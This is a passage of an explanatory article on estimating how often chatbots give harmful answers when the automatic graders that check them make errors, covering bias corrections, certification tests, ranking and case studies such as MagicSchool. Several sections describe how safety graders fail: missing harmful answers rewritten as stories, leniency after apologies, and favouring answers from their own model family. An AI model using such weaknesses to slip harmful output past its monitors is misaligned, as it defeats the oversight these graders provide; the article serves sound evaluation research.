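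Because the variance is divided by J², the standard error is divided by J. The straight line that relates p to θ has slope J, so an error of one point in the height of the line becomes an error of 1/J points in θ. Suppose the true rate is 50%, with 100 calibration answers of each kind and unlimited graded answers. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, J is 0.8 and the 95% interval is about ±5 points. With both at 0.6, J is 0.2 and the interval is ±34 points. The smaller J widens the interval by a factor of four, and the rest of the increase arises because error rates near one half are harder to estimate.

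Lee and colleagues tested their intervals in simulations with a specificity of 0.7, a sensitivity of 0.9, 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Across 21 true rates, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals built from the raw measured rate almost never contained it, except when the true rate was close to the value at which false positives and false negatives cancel.

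They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. They estimated how often each of six models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, won against random opponents, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. In each of 100 trials, they put a random 10% of the votes in the calibration set and the rest in the test set. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 points. The experiment shows that the intervals account properly for sampling error, but it doesn't test whether the grader's error rates stay the same when the setting changes, because both sets came from the same pool of votes.

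### Dividing the calibration labels

Since the specificity dominates the uncertainty when harm is rare, most of the calibration labels should go to harmless answers. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate grader, the interval is shortest when

m0 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√κ·m1, where κ = (1 − q0)/(1 − q1).

At a measured rate of 2.78%, the example grader needs about 11 labelled harmless answers for every labelled harmful one. With 200 labels, using 183 harmless and 17 harmful answers gives a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 for an even split. Because κ depends on the error rates, they suggest first labelling a pilot sample of perhaps ten answers of each kind.

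Nobody knows which answers are harmful until an expert has read them. Harmless answers are easy to find when harm is rare, but at a true rate of 1%, an expert would have to read about 1,700 random answers to find 17 harmful ones. Taking the harmful answers only from those the grader flagged would exclude every one it missed, so the estimated sensitivity would be 100%.

### Five estimators and what each one holds fixed

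The Rogan-Gladen formula is one of several ways to combine grader output with reference labels. Lee and colleagues compare five, each of which is correct only if a particular quantity is the same in the calibration set and in deployment. The table applies all five to two earlier examples. Both start from a random calibration sample with a true rate of 10% and a measured rate of 9.8%. In the first, only the true rate changes, falling to 1%. In the second, retraining removes most of the blatantly harmful answers, and both the error rates and the predictive relation change.

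| Estimator | Calculation | What must hold | True rate now 1% | After retraining, true rate 3.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The measured rate | Misses and false flags cancel | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Calibration only | The true rate in the calibration set | Same true rate | 10% | 10% |
| Difference | The measured rate, plus the true rate minus the measured rate in the calibration set | Same net error | 3.0% | 4.3% |
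| Conditional calibration | Old predictive values, weighted by the new shares of flagged and passed answers | Stable predictive relation | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen | (p + q0 − 1)/J | Stable error rates | 1.0% | 2.7% |

The difference estimator is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It uses the reference labels to measure how far the grader's average is from the truth, then shifts the new average by that amount. In the calibration set the grader's average was 0.2 points too low, but at a true rate of 1% it is 1.8 points too high, so adding the old 0.2-point adjustment makes the estimate slightly worse.

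Lee and colleagues simulated the same comparison with a grader that accepted 90% of correct answers (sensitivity 0.9) and rejected 70% of incorrect ones (specificity 0.7). They fixed the test accuracy at 0.5 and varied the accuracy in the calibration set from 0.25 to 0.75. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout. At a calibration accuracy of 0.25, these rates imply a naive estimate of 0.60, a difference estimate of 0.40 and a conditional calibration estimate of 0.32, compared with the true 0.5.

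This result follows from the set-up, since the simulation kept the error rates constant. A simulation that kept the predictive relation constant would have favoured conditional calibration. The simulation still shows how badly the popular methods can fail when only the true rate changes. Prediction-powered methods can avoid this failure. *Prediction-Powered Inference* includes a separate version for label shift, which estimates the confusion matrix from the labelled data and produces valid intervals for the new proportions.

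### When nothing has shifted

If the calibration set is a random sample of the very answers one wants to measure, the ranking changes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the basic difference estimator then has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect grader with J above zero. A tuned version called PPI++ does better still. It starts from the true rate among the human labels and adds a fraction λ of the gap between the grader's flag rates in the two sets:

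θ = θ(calibration) + λ·[p(deployment) − p(calibration)].

At λ = 0 this estimator uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the difference estimator. The best λ is larger when the grader is more informative. Chen and colleagues show that with the best λ, no other standard estimator has lower variance in large samples, and that fitting the true rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood does equally well.

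Rogan-Gladen does worse because it uses a random calibration sample only to estimate the grader's error rates, even though the proportion of harmful answers in that sample is also an estimate of the true rate. Because the formula doesn't use that proportion, it still works when the proportion in the calibration set is wrong.

PPI++ can give much narrower intervals than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. Both graders were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. With a tenth of the votes as calibration labels, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen, which is close to useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. But a tenth of the votes was only 41 to 49 labels per pair, and an ordinary interval from 45 human labels alone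 would be about 0.25 wide at a win rate near one half. The graders therefore seem to have added little with either method.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of labels. The method fits the true rate and both error rates by maximum likelihood, but confines each error rate to a range that the labelled data make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when the method also grouped answers by the grader's confidence. These gains are modest, and they too depend on both sets of answers coming from the same model.

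Chen and colleagues leave shifts between calibration and deployment to future work, so their findings don't contradict Lee and colleagues'. PPI++ is the better choice for someone who can label a fresh random sample of deployment traffic. If they have only an old or deliberately balanced calibration set, they need Rogan-Gladen, which requires the grader's error rates to be the same in deployment as in that set.

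### When to spend the labels on direct evaluation instead

A developer who can get expert labels could skip the grader and count how many answers the experts call harmful. The table shows how many expert labels each method needs to match the precision of 100 labels counted directly. Its numbers are derived from Chen and colleagues' variance formulas for the example grader, assuming unlimited graded answers and a random calibration sample from deployment.

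| Method | True rate 10% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 61 | 349 |
| Difference estimator | 42 | 217 |
| PPI++ | 38 | 78 |

At a true rate of 10%, using the grader reduces the number of labels needed with every method. At 1%, correcting the grader with Rogan-Gladen takes more than three times as many labels as not using the grader, because the false-positive rate is twice the true rate and even a small error in estimating it greatly distorts the estimated true rate. PPI++ avoids needing extra labels by giving the grader less weight, but it saves only about a fifth of the labels.

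For unlimited graded answers, Rogan-Gladen beats direct evaluation when

J²·θ(1 − θ) > θ·q1(1 − q1) + (1 − θ)·q0(1 − q0).

For the example grader, this holds at true rates between about 4% and 72%. Lee and colleagues derive the case where sensitivity and specificity are equal. Unless both exceed about 85%, the grader doesn't help at any true rate, and at 90% it helps only for true rates between 17% and 83%. Many of the behaviours that safety teams worry about are much rarer than 17%.

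Correction is more worthwhile if the developer can reuse the calibration set. To measure a true rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.25 points, experts would have to label about 1,600 answers for each evaluation. Rogan-Gladen reaches the same precision with 100,000 graded answers and a calibration set of about 5,800, nearly all harmless. By the fourth evaluation, it has required fewer expert labels in total. But reusing the set repeats the same calibration error in every evaluation, so averaging the results doesn't remove it, and Fiedler warns that sharing a calibration between models is safe only if the grader errs equally on each.

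### Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit α, such as 2%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The starting assumption is that the failure rate is at least α, and the developer certifies the model only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. If the true failure rate is exactly α, the developer should certify the model no more than, say, 5% of the time.

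Their method converts the limit into the grader's terms. If the true rate were exactly α, the grader would flag a share

α′ = (1 − q0) + J·α.

For the example grader and a limit of 2%, α′ is 3.56%. With perfectly known error rates and unlimited graded answers, any measured rate below 3.56% would be enough. In practice, the cut-off must be lower to allow for uncertainty:

cut-off = α′ − 1.645·√[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − α)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 ].

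The number 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk. The three terms under the square root are the same sources of uncertainty as before, calculated at the limit.

With 10,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones, the cut-off is 1.3%. The example grader flags 2% of harmless answers, so even a model that never misbehaves would almost certainly fail. With 2,000 harmless answers in the calibration set, the cut-off rises to about 2.96%. A model with a true rate of 1% has an expected measured rate of 2.78% and would pass about 69% of the time. With expert labels on 2,100 random answers and no grader, the same model would pass about 99% of the time.

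Feng and colleagues prove when the grader improves the chance of certifying a good model. For large samples, the condition is

J² > [ α²·q1(1 − q1)/θ + (1 − α)²·q0(1 − q0)/(1 − θ) ] / [ θ(1 − θ) ].

For a limit of 2% and a true rate of 1%, the right-hand side is about 2.6. J² cannot exceed 1, so the test with the example grader is weaker than a direct one. For a limit of 25% and a true rate of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.40, which is below the grader's J² of 0.61.

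They tried the method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, with Llama models as graders. It kept the rate of wrongful certifications near the intended 5%, and with good graders it certified more good models than direct testing did. Tests built on prediction-powered inference usually certified even more. But when the error rates were known exactly, the grader-based test beat every alternative. Estimating those rates from a small sample weakens the test, and they call this loss the oracle gap.

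The guarantee relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues caution may be inaccurate for very small calibration sets or rare failures. They suggest that a developer certifying a rare failure use exact binomial intervals for the error rates. They also require the grader to be chosen on data separate from the calibration set. Someone who tries ten graders on the calibration set and keeps the one that looks best will tend to overestimate its accuracy, and may then certify a model that is over the limit.

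## What can be predicted without correcting the grader

For a rare kind of harm, correcting a grader can require more expert labels than counting the harm directly. But a developer can still use the straight line that Lee and colleagues invert in their correction, p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, without knowing q0 or J. As long as both stay the same and J is above zero, a higher true rate θ gives a higher measured rate p.

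### Order, differences and ratios

Suppose a grader catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 20 in every 100,000 harmless ones. If one chatbot gives 10 harmful answers per 100,000, the grader flags 8 of them and 20 harmless answers, for a total of 28. If another chatbot gives 30, the grader flags 24 of them and 20 harmless answers, for a total of 44. The grader ranks the chatbots correctly, but the second appears to give about 1.6 times as many harmful answers as the first when it actually gives three times as many.

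The measured difference is J times the true one, as before, so 20 shows up as 16. False positives cancel in a difference but not in a ratio:

p2/p1 = (1 − q0 + J·θ2) / (1 − q0 + J·θ1).

The table varies the false positives and keeps the sensitivity at 80%.

| False positives per 100,000 | Reading at a true rate of 10 | Reading at a true rate of 30 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 24 | 16 | 3.0 |
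| 20 | 28 | 44 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 208 | 224 | 16 | 1.1 |

Missed cases alone don't change the ratio between two chatbots' counts, because a grader that finds 80% of the harmful answers from each reduces both counts by the same proportion. When harm is rare, false positives cause nearly all the error in ratios. They also make improvements look smaller. If a developer cuts the true rate by two thirds, from 30 to 10, the measured rate falls by only 36%.

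False positives also make it harder to put the two chatbots in the right order. With 100,000 answers from each chatbot, the grader with 20 false positives would get the order wrong about 3% of the time. It needs about 2.8 times as many answers as a perfect grader to separate the chatbots equally clearly. The grader with 200 false positives needs about 17 times as many as a perfect grader.

A grader can rank systems correctly without constant error rates, since its measured rate only has to rise with the true one. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 graders' scores for answers from 63 systems with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Some graders exaggerated the gaps between systems. Where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to favour it more than 90% of the time. Constant error rates can't widen gaps like this, because J is never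 above 1. The study suggests that disagreement among the voters makes human win rates less extreme, or that graders recognise strong systems by features such as style. Such a grader can still rank systems correctly, but the size of the gaps it measures means little.

### Checking a forecast with the same grader

Before release, a developer runs a new chatbot on realistic questions, and the grader flags 28 answers per 100,000. The developer forecasts the same rate after release, and the grader duly flags 28 per 100,000 there too. This match is compatible with very different true rates:

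- 10 per 100,000, if the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and adds 20 false positives;
- 35 per 100,000, if it has the same sensitivity and no false positives;
- 280 per 100,000, if it catches only a tenth of the harmful answers and has no false positives;
- zero, if every flag is false.

If the true rate is the same in the test and after release, a grader with any fixed sensitivity and specificity will give matching readings, so a successful forecast gives no information about those two values. It does support the claim that the test questions resembled real use, but the readings could also match because a change in the true rate offset a change in the grader's errors.

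Using the same grader also makes bad forecasts look better. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 in the test and 30 after release, the developer compares measured rates of 28 and 44, so the forecast appears to be off by a factor of 1.6 instead of 3. With 200 false positives per 100,000, it would appear to be off by only 8%. This affects OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave after release, and any other forecasts judged by the ratio of predicted to observed rates.

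*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a university blog post on search engines, describes an extreme hypothetical case in which the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 then gets a perfect score, however poor its results are. A chatbot developer would do something similar by blocking every answer the grader flags and then using the same grader to count the harmful answers that reached users. The count would be close to zero, and all the harmful answers that got through would be ones the grader had missed.

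### What a low reading proves

There cannot be more false flags than flags. False flags make up a share (1 − θ)·(1 − q0) of all answers, so

1 − q0 ≤ p / (1 − θ).

When harm is rare, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about the measured rate. At a measured rate of 28 per 100,000, the grader's specificity on those answers is at least about 99.97%. A developer would need about 11,000 expert-labeled harmless answers with no false flags to establish this with 95% confidence.

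ONS, the UK's statistics office, had data of this kind from its household survey of COVID-19 infections. In late June 2020, 12 of 23,203 participants in England tested positive. Even if all 12 results were false, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, or at most about 0.09% after allowing for chance. The hypothetical test in the US Food and Drug Administration's letter, with 98% specificity, would have given about 460 false positives.

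In November 2020, ONS put the false-positive rate even lower, at under 0.005%. ONS's *Accuracy and confidence* (2021) cites hundreds of thousands of summer tests that yielded very few positives. But the June count alone cannot support such a low figure, because putting the false-positive rate below the measured positivity rate requires evidence that some of the positives were real.

The June result does not show how many infections the test missed, because a test that missed half of them could have given the same count. Other studies suggested a sensitivity of 85% to 98%, but ONS did not know the true figure, so it regularly published the share of people who would test positive instead of the share infected. It also estimated that the share infected in England that November was 1.46% if the sensitivity was between 85% and 95%, and 2.22% if it was between 45% and 75%.

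A low reading limits the true rate only if we also know that the grader catches at least some minimum share of harmful answers. Correct flags make up a share θ·q1 of all answers, which also cannot exceed p, so θ ≤ p/q1. If the grader catches at least 80% of harmful answers, a reading of 28 per 100,000 means a true rate of at most 35 per 100,000. If it might catch only 1%, the true rate could be as high as 2,800 per 100,000.

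Two readings together also give a lower limit on the number of correct flags. If the grader's error rates are the same for both chatbots, it has at most about 28 false positives per 100,000, so at least 16 of the 44 flags on the second chatbot are correct. The same reasoning applies to the COVID survey. By early November, an estimated 1.16% of people in Wales would have tested positive. If the test's false-positive rate was still no higher than the June limit, more than nine in ten of those positives were real.

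### Ranking systems with a grader that is unreliable on single answers

A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% is only slightly better than a coin toss on any one answer. If one system gives harmful answers 20% of the time and another 30%, the grader flags 44% of the first system's answers and 46% of the second's. With 1,000 answers from each, it ranks the two systems correctly about 82% of the time, and with 10,000 it does so 99.8% of the time. The errors on separate answers are independent, so they largely cancel.

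A grader's errors don't cancel out if they have the same cause across one system's answers, such as that system's style. If these errors produce a wrong ranking, grading more answers only makes that ranking more certain. How well a grader ranks systems therefore depends on how its errors are spread across them, as well as how many it makes. Consistent with this, Gera and colleagues found that the best graders of single answers were not always the best at ranking systems.

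Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of performance on the same data. Five language models judged 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where one user had already voted on each pair. The answers came from nine systems, which Han and Kim ranked by the votes and by each grader's verdicts. The table gives agreement with the votes on single pairs (Cohen's kappa) and agreement between the rankings (Kendall's tau). For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

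| Grader | Agreement on single pairs | Agreement on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna (reasoning off) | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Averaging worked well for Flash-Lite and Haiku. With 25 verdicts per pair of systems, they reliably picked the system people preferred in 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference. Human votes needed samples of 50 or more for eight of those pairs. But before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim had predicted that the median agreement on rankings would exceed 0.8, and it was 0.67. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus 5.5 failed to recover the human preference in 8 of the 23 pairs and Luna in 16. Some of these errors were tied to particular systems. For instance, Claude Opus 4 ranked seventh of nine in the human votes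 but fourth in the verdicts of both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Users' votes don't measure correctness, so the larger models may have applied a different standard rather than a worse one.

Agreement with human rankings also depends on how much the systems differ. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, obtained rank correlations above 0.90 with Chatbot Arena, but agreement fell sharply among systems with similar human ratings. They had excluded pairs that the human votes could not separate, so uncertainty in those votes does not explain the fall. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding more varied systems can raise the correlation even if the grader cannot tell the best ones apart. A high correlation across dozens of systems therefore gives a developer little assurance that the grader can choose correctly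 between two versions of one model.

How well a grader ranks models also depends on the task. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, rank correlations with human panels were typically 0.35 or lower, and changing the grader often reordered the models. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, stricter graders gave lower scores but kept the 12 systems in much the same order. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on the work of magistrates, four graders agreed almost perfectly on the order, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. *Magis-Bench* takes this as a sign that the graders respond to real differences in quality, but they would agree just as well if they all had the same bias. Gera and colleagues did find biases that most of their graders shared, such as overrating a model called Athene-70B, which many ranked first.

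Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much graders' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people, so a single unusual voter could not distort it. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The number of independent votes that k graders are worth is

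k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.391 here, so the nine graders were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar graders could be worth more than 2.6.

This formula also applies to one grader's errors on many answers from the same system. If those errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, then 10,000 answers give about as much information as 99 independent ones. A standard error calculated as if all 10,000 were independent would be about ten times too small.

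### Rare failures at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and handles millions of messages from teachers and students each month. It uses 21 graders, each checking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or giving unearned praise. Real failures are rare, and false alarms took up most of the analysts' time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced the false alarms.

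The team ran the graders on 2,482 synthetic cases designed to be difficult. Reviewers confirmed 24 of the 4,002 flags raised by the original graders, a predictive value (precision) of 0.6%. After the changes, reviewers confirmed 43 of 88 flags, or 49%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people checked all 88 later flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier ones.

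The team made three changes:

- Most graders now judge each answer three to five times and flag it only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost low.
- Each grader uses whichever of three language models worked best for its task.
- The instructions reserve a fail for clear and serious cases. The praise grader used to fail any answer with three phrases of excessive praise close together. It now requires at least five, and the praise must also be obvious on a first reading and crowd out the teaching.

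In an early trial with three of the graders, going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40%. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of answers independently on each run, all three runs would be wrong only once in a million answers. Most of the flagged answers therefore drew a flag every time, and more runs would not have helped much. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new instructions caused most of the improvement, although they did not test each change separately. The new instructions also narrow what counts as a failure, and part of the improvement comes from this change in definition.

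The 49% precision may not hold in live use, because the team chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases and because precision depends on how common real failures are. If real failures were ten times rarer in live traffic and the graders' error rates stayed the same, about 9% of flags would be correct.

Eight of the graders flagged none of the 2,482 cases. This shows that they raise few false alarms on such cases, but a grader that never flagged anything would have done equally well. To check that the graders still worked, the team wrote 570 examples of blatant failures, 12 to 79 per grader, and the final graders caught all of them. A perfect score is compatible with a sensitivity to failures of this kind as low as 73.5% for the grader with 12 examples and 95.4% for the grader with 79.

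Sensitivity to real failures could be much lower. The team dropped borderline examples and any on which human reviewers and language models disagreed, so the set contains only failures that language models had already recognised. It then used the same set to choose the final graders. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and say that the result does not estimate the share of real failures caught. If a quarter of real failures were this blatant, a grader that caught all of those but only 40% of the rest would score 100% on the synthetic set with a true sensitivity of 55%. Requiring every run to agree adds to the concern, because a subtle failure passes if even one run is lenient.

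The set is more informative when a grader misses something. The team rejected one candidate for the student-safety grader after it passed a reply that answered a student's academic question but ignored the student's message that everything was falling apart.

Estimating how many real failures the graders miss would require reading a random sample of the answers they pass. If one in 10,000 of those answers contained a failure, a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would still have a 37% chance of finding none. MagicSchool relies on user reports to find new kinds of failure that its synthetic cases do not cover.

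## When the grader's errors depend on what it is grading

MagicSchool's graders caught every blatant failure in a synthetic test, but nobody knows how many subtle failures they miss. This matters because a frozen grader's sensitivity is an average over the mix of violations in the material it grades, so it can change when that mix changes.

Suppose a grader catches 90% of blatant violations and 50% of subtle ones. If a fifth of the violations are subtle, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If that share rises to three fifths, its sensitivity falls to 66%. Suppose the true rate stays at 10% and the false-positive rate at 2%. The measured rate then falls from 10% to 8.4%, and a developer who corrects it with the old error rates gets 8%. Violations appear to have dropped by a fifth because more of them are subtle, although the true rate hasn't changed.

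### Spectrum effects in medicine

Doctors call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned in a 1978 paper that a clinical study can misrepresent a test if it covers too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. A second study, in the general population, finds 72% and 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures, but only 50% by the second's. The test does better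 in the hospital because the patients there are mostly clear cases. A calibration set of blatant violations and small talk would overstate a grader's accuracy in the same way.

A test's sensitivity falls when more of the cases are mild, and its specificity falls when more of the people without the disease have something that resembles it. For example, a blood marker for heart failure also rises in kidney failure. A safety grader can have the same problem with harmless answers that discuss something dangerous. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of tissue samples checked for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, notes much evidence that specificity varies between groups of patients, but says researchers report changes in sensitivity much less often.

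Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between a test's error rates and how common the disease was. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. Error rates can also differ between populations with the same prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% where the underlying trait followed a bell curve, but 98% and 99% where most people were far from the diagnostic threshold.

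### Style, length and difficulty

Writing style alone can change a safety grader's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as a bullet list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewrites matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows how four open-source safety graders handled the originals and the stories.

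| Grader | Harmful answers missed: original | Harmful answers missed: story | False-positive rate: original | False-positive rate: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 answers, so differences of a few points may be chance. But the HarmBench grader missed 12 more harmful answers when they were told as stories. Suppose a developer calibrates this grader on the original answers and then uses it on a model that writes stories and is harmful 10% of the time. The grader would flag 19% of that model's answers, which is less than the 22% that the calibration predicts for a model that is never harmful, so the corrected rate would be −4.5%.

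Formatting has a large effect on graders that compare two answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five graders pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. The share of pairs in which the grader preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred plain prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. An unbiased grader would score zero. In a check on 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time, so markdown being easier to read may not fully explain the graders' preference.

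Studies disagree about whether graders favour longer answers. When Soumik expanded answers to nearly three times their length without making them better, the same kind of score was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in favour of the longer answer. It was −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, though with 50 pairs a score that small could be chance. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders, with correlations below 0.011. Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of grader does not explain the disagreement, but the method may. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in many ways besides length, while Soumik's pairs isolate length. Soumik's result is probably more relevant to a developer whose new model pads its answers.

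Safety graders may also rely on phrases that usually accompany safe answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested apologies, which are common in refusals, and citations, which are common in safe answers about topics prone to misinformation. It concluded that language models are not robust to such features when they grade safety. If an apology makes a grader more lenient, the grader's sensitivity depends on how often the graded model apologises before giving harmful help.

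Harder material also changes the errors, and the change differs between graders. Norman and colleagues compared graders on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Its agreement with the reference labels (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.47 to 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.49 to 0.88. A developer who chose a grader using one benchmark could therefore have chosen a poor one for the other.

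*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) changed only the mix of cases. Its graders compared answers to questions about images and tended to prefer the more informative answer, even when it was wrong. In the original data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, and the graders were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised this share to 50% by removing some of the other pairs, the graders' accuracy fell to just above chance. The graders must therefore have been wrong on most of the misleading pairs in the original data too.

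### A preference for related models

A grader may also favour answers from its own model or model family. This is hard to measure because a good model's answers deserve high marks from every grader, including the model itself. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for others is a misleading measure of this bias. Across 9,312 verdicts from four families of open models, Qwen looked biased by 16 points on this measure and Yi not at all, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

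When four graders judged the same answers, each favored those from its own model family. Yi's answers received 7.6 points more support from the Yi grader than from the other three. The gap was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Accounting for human verdicts on quality did not reduce the effect. One possible cause is familiarity. Text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word fragment, and allowing for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This correlation does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

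Other studies disagree about how general self-preference is. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after adjusting for quality and excluding two graders that barely distinguished good work from bad. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a model may vote for its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard for it. It proposes comparing those votes with the same grader's votes for wrong answers from a similarly capable model. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, still found self-preference when several graders scored the same answer. Telling the graders which model wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would do little to reduce it.

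The preference is small compared with the effect of markdown, but it can still change the order of closely ranked chatbots. Awuni and colleagues found an average lift of 6.7 points, while the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 chatbot ranking was 1.1 points.

### Comparing two models with one calibration

Suppose two models each give harmful answers 10% of the time. A grader catches 80% of the harmful answers from both, but it wrongly flags 1% of the first model's harmless answers and 4% of the second's. The measured rates are 8.9% and 11.6%. If the developer has calibration labels only for the first model and uses them to correct both rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 10% for the first model but (11.6% − 1%)/0.79, or about 13.4%, for the second. The correction widens the false gap between the models from 2.7 points to 3.4.

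Sharing a calibration always has this effect. The false-positive rate is the same in both corrections, so it cancels, and

corrected difference = measured difference / J.

Since J is between 0 and 1 for a useful but imperfect grader, a shared calibration enlarges any measured difference between two models, whether real or not, and never reverses its direction. If the wrong model scores higher before the correction, its lead will be larger afterwards.

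Fiedler derives the size of the error. If a developer corrects model A's measured rate with error rates from model B, the estimate for A is off by

[ θA·Δq1 − (1 − θA)·Δq0 ] / JB,

where Δq1 and Δq0 are the sensitivity and specificity for A minus those for B. When the target is rare, 1 − θA is close to 1, so a difference in specificity does most of the damage. When the target is common, for example when Y = 1 means a correct answer and the model usually answers correctly, a difference in sensitivity matters more. In both cases the error is divided by J, so the same mismatch does four times as much damage at a J of 0.2 as at 0.8.

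A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a grader's errors depend on what it is grading. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and pressed them in different ways to give an answer. An automatic grader checked whether each reply made up facts. Its overall F1 score, which combines sensitivity with predictive value, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate was 2.6% for one way of asking and 33.3% for another. With only 48 replies per condition, the differences across all six were not statistically significant.

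Crayton then compared labels on 300 matched cases. In the automatic grader's labels, a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced made-up facts 9.3 points more often than a neutral one. In the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points and could have been zero. The 7-point gap between these estimates had a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. Because the reference labels came from another language model, the study shows that the grader's disagreement with a second model depended on the prompt. This is weaker evidence than disagreement with people would be.

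### Fiedler's simulations and the MMLU-Pro test

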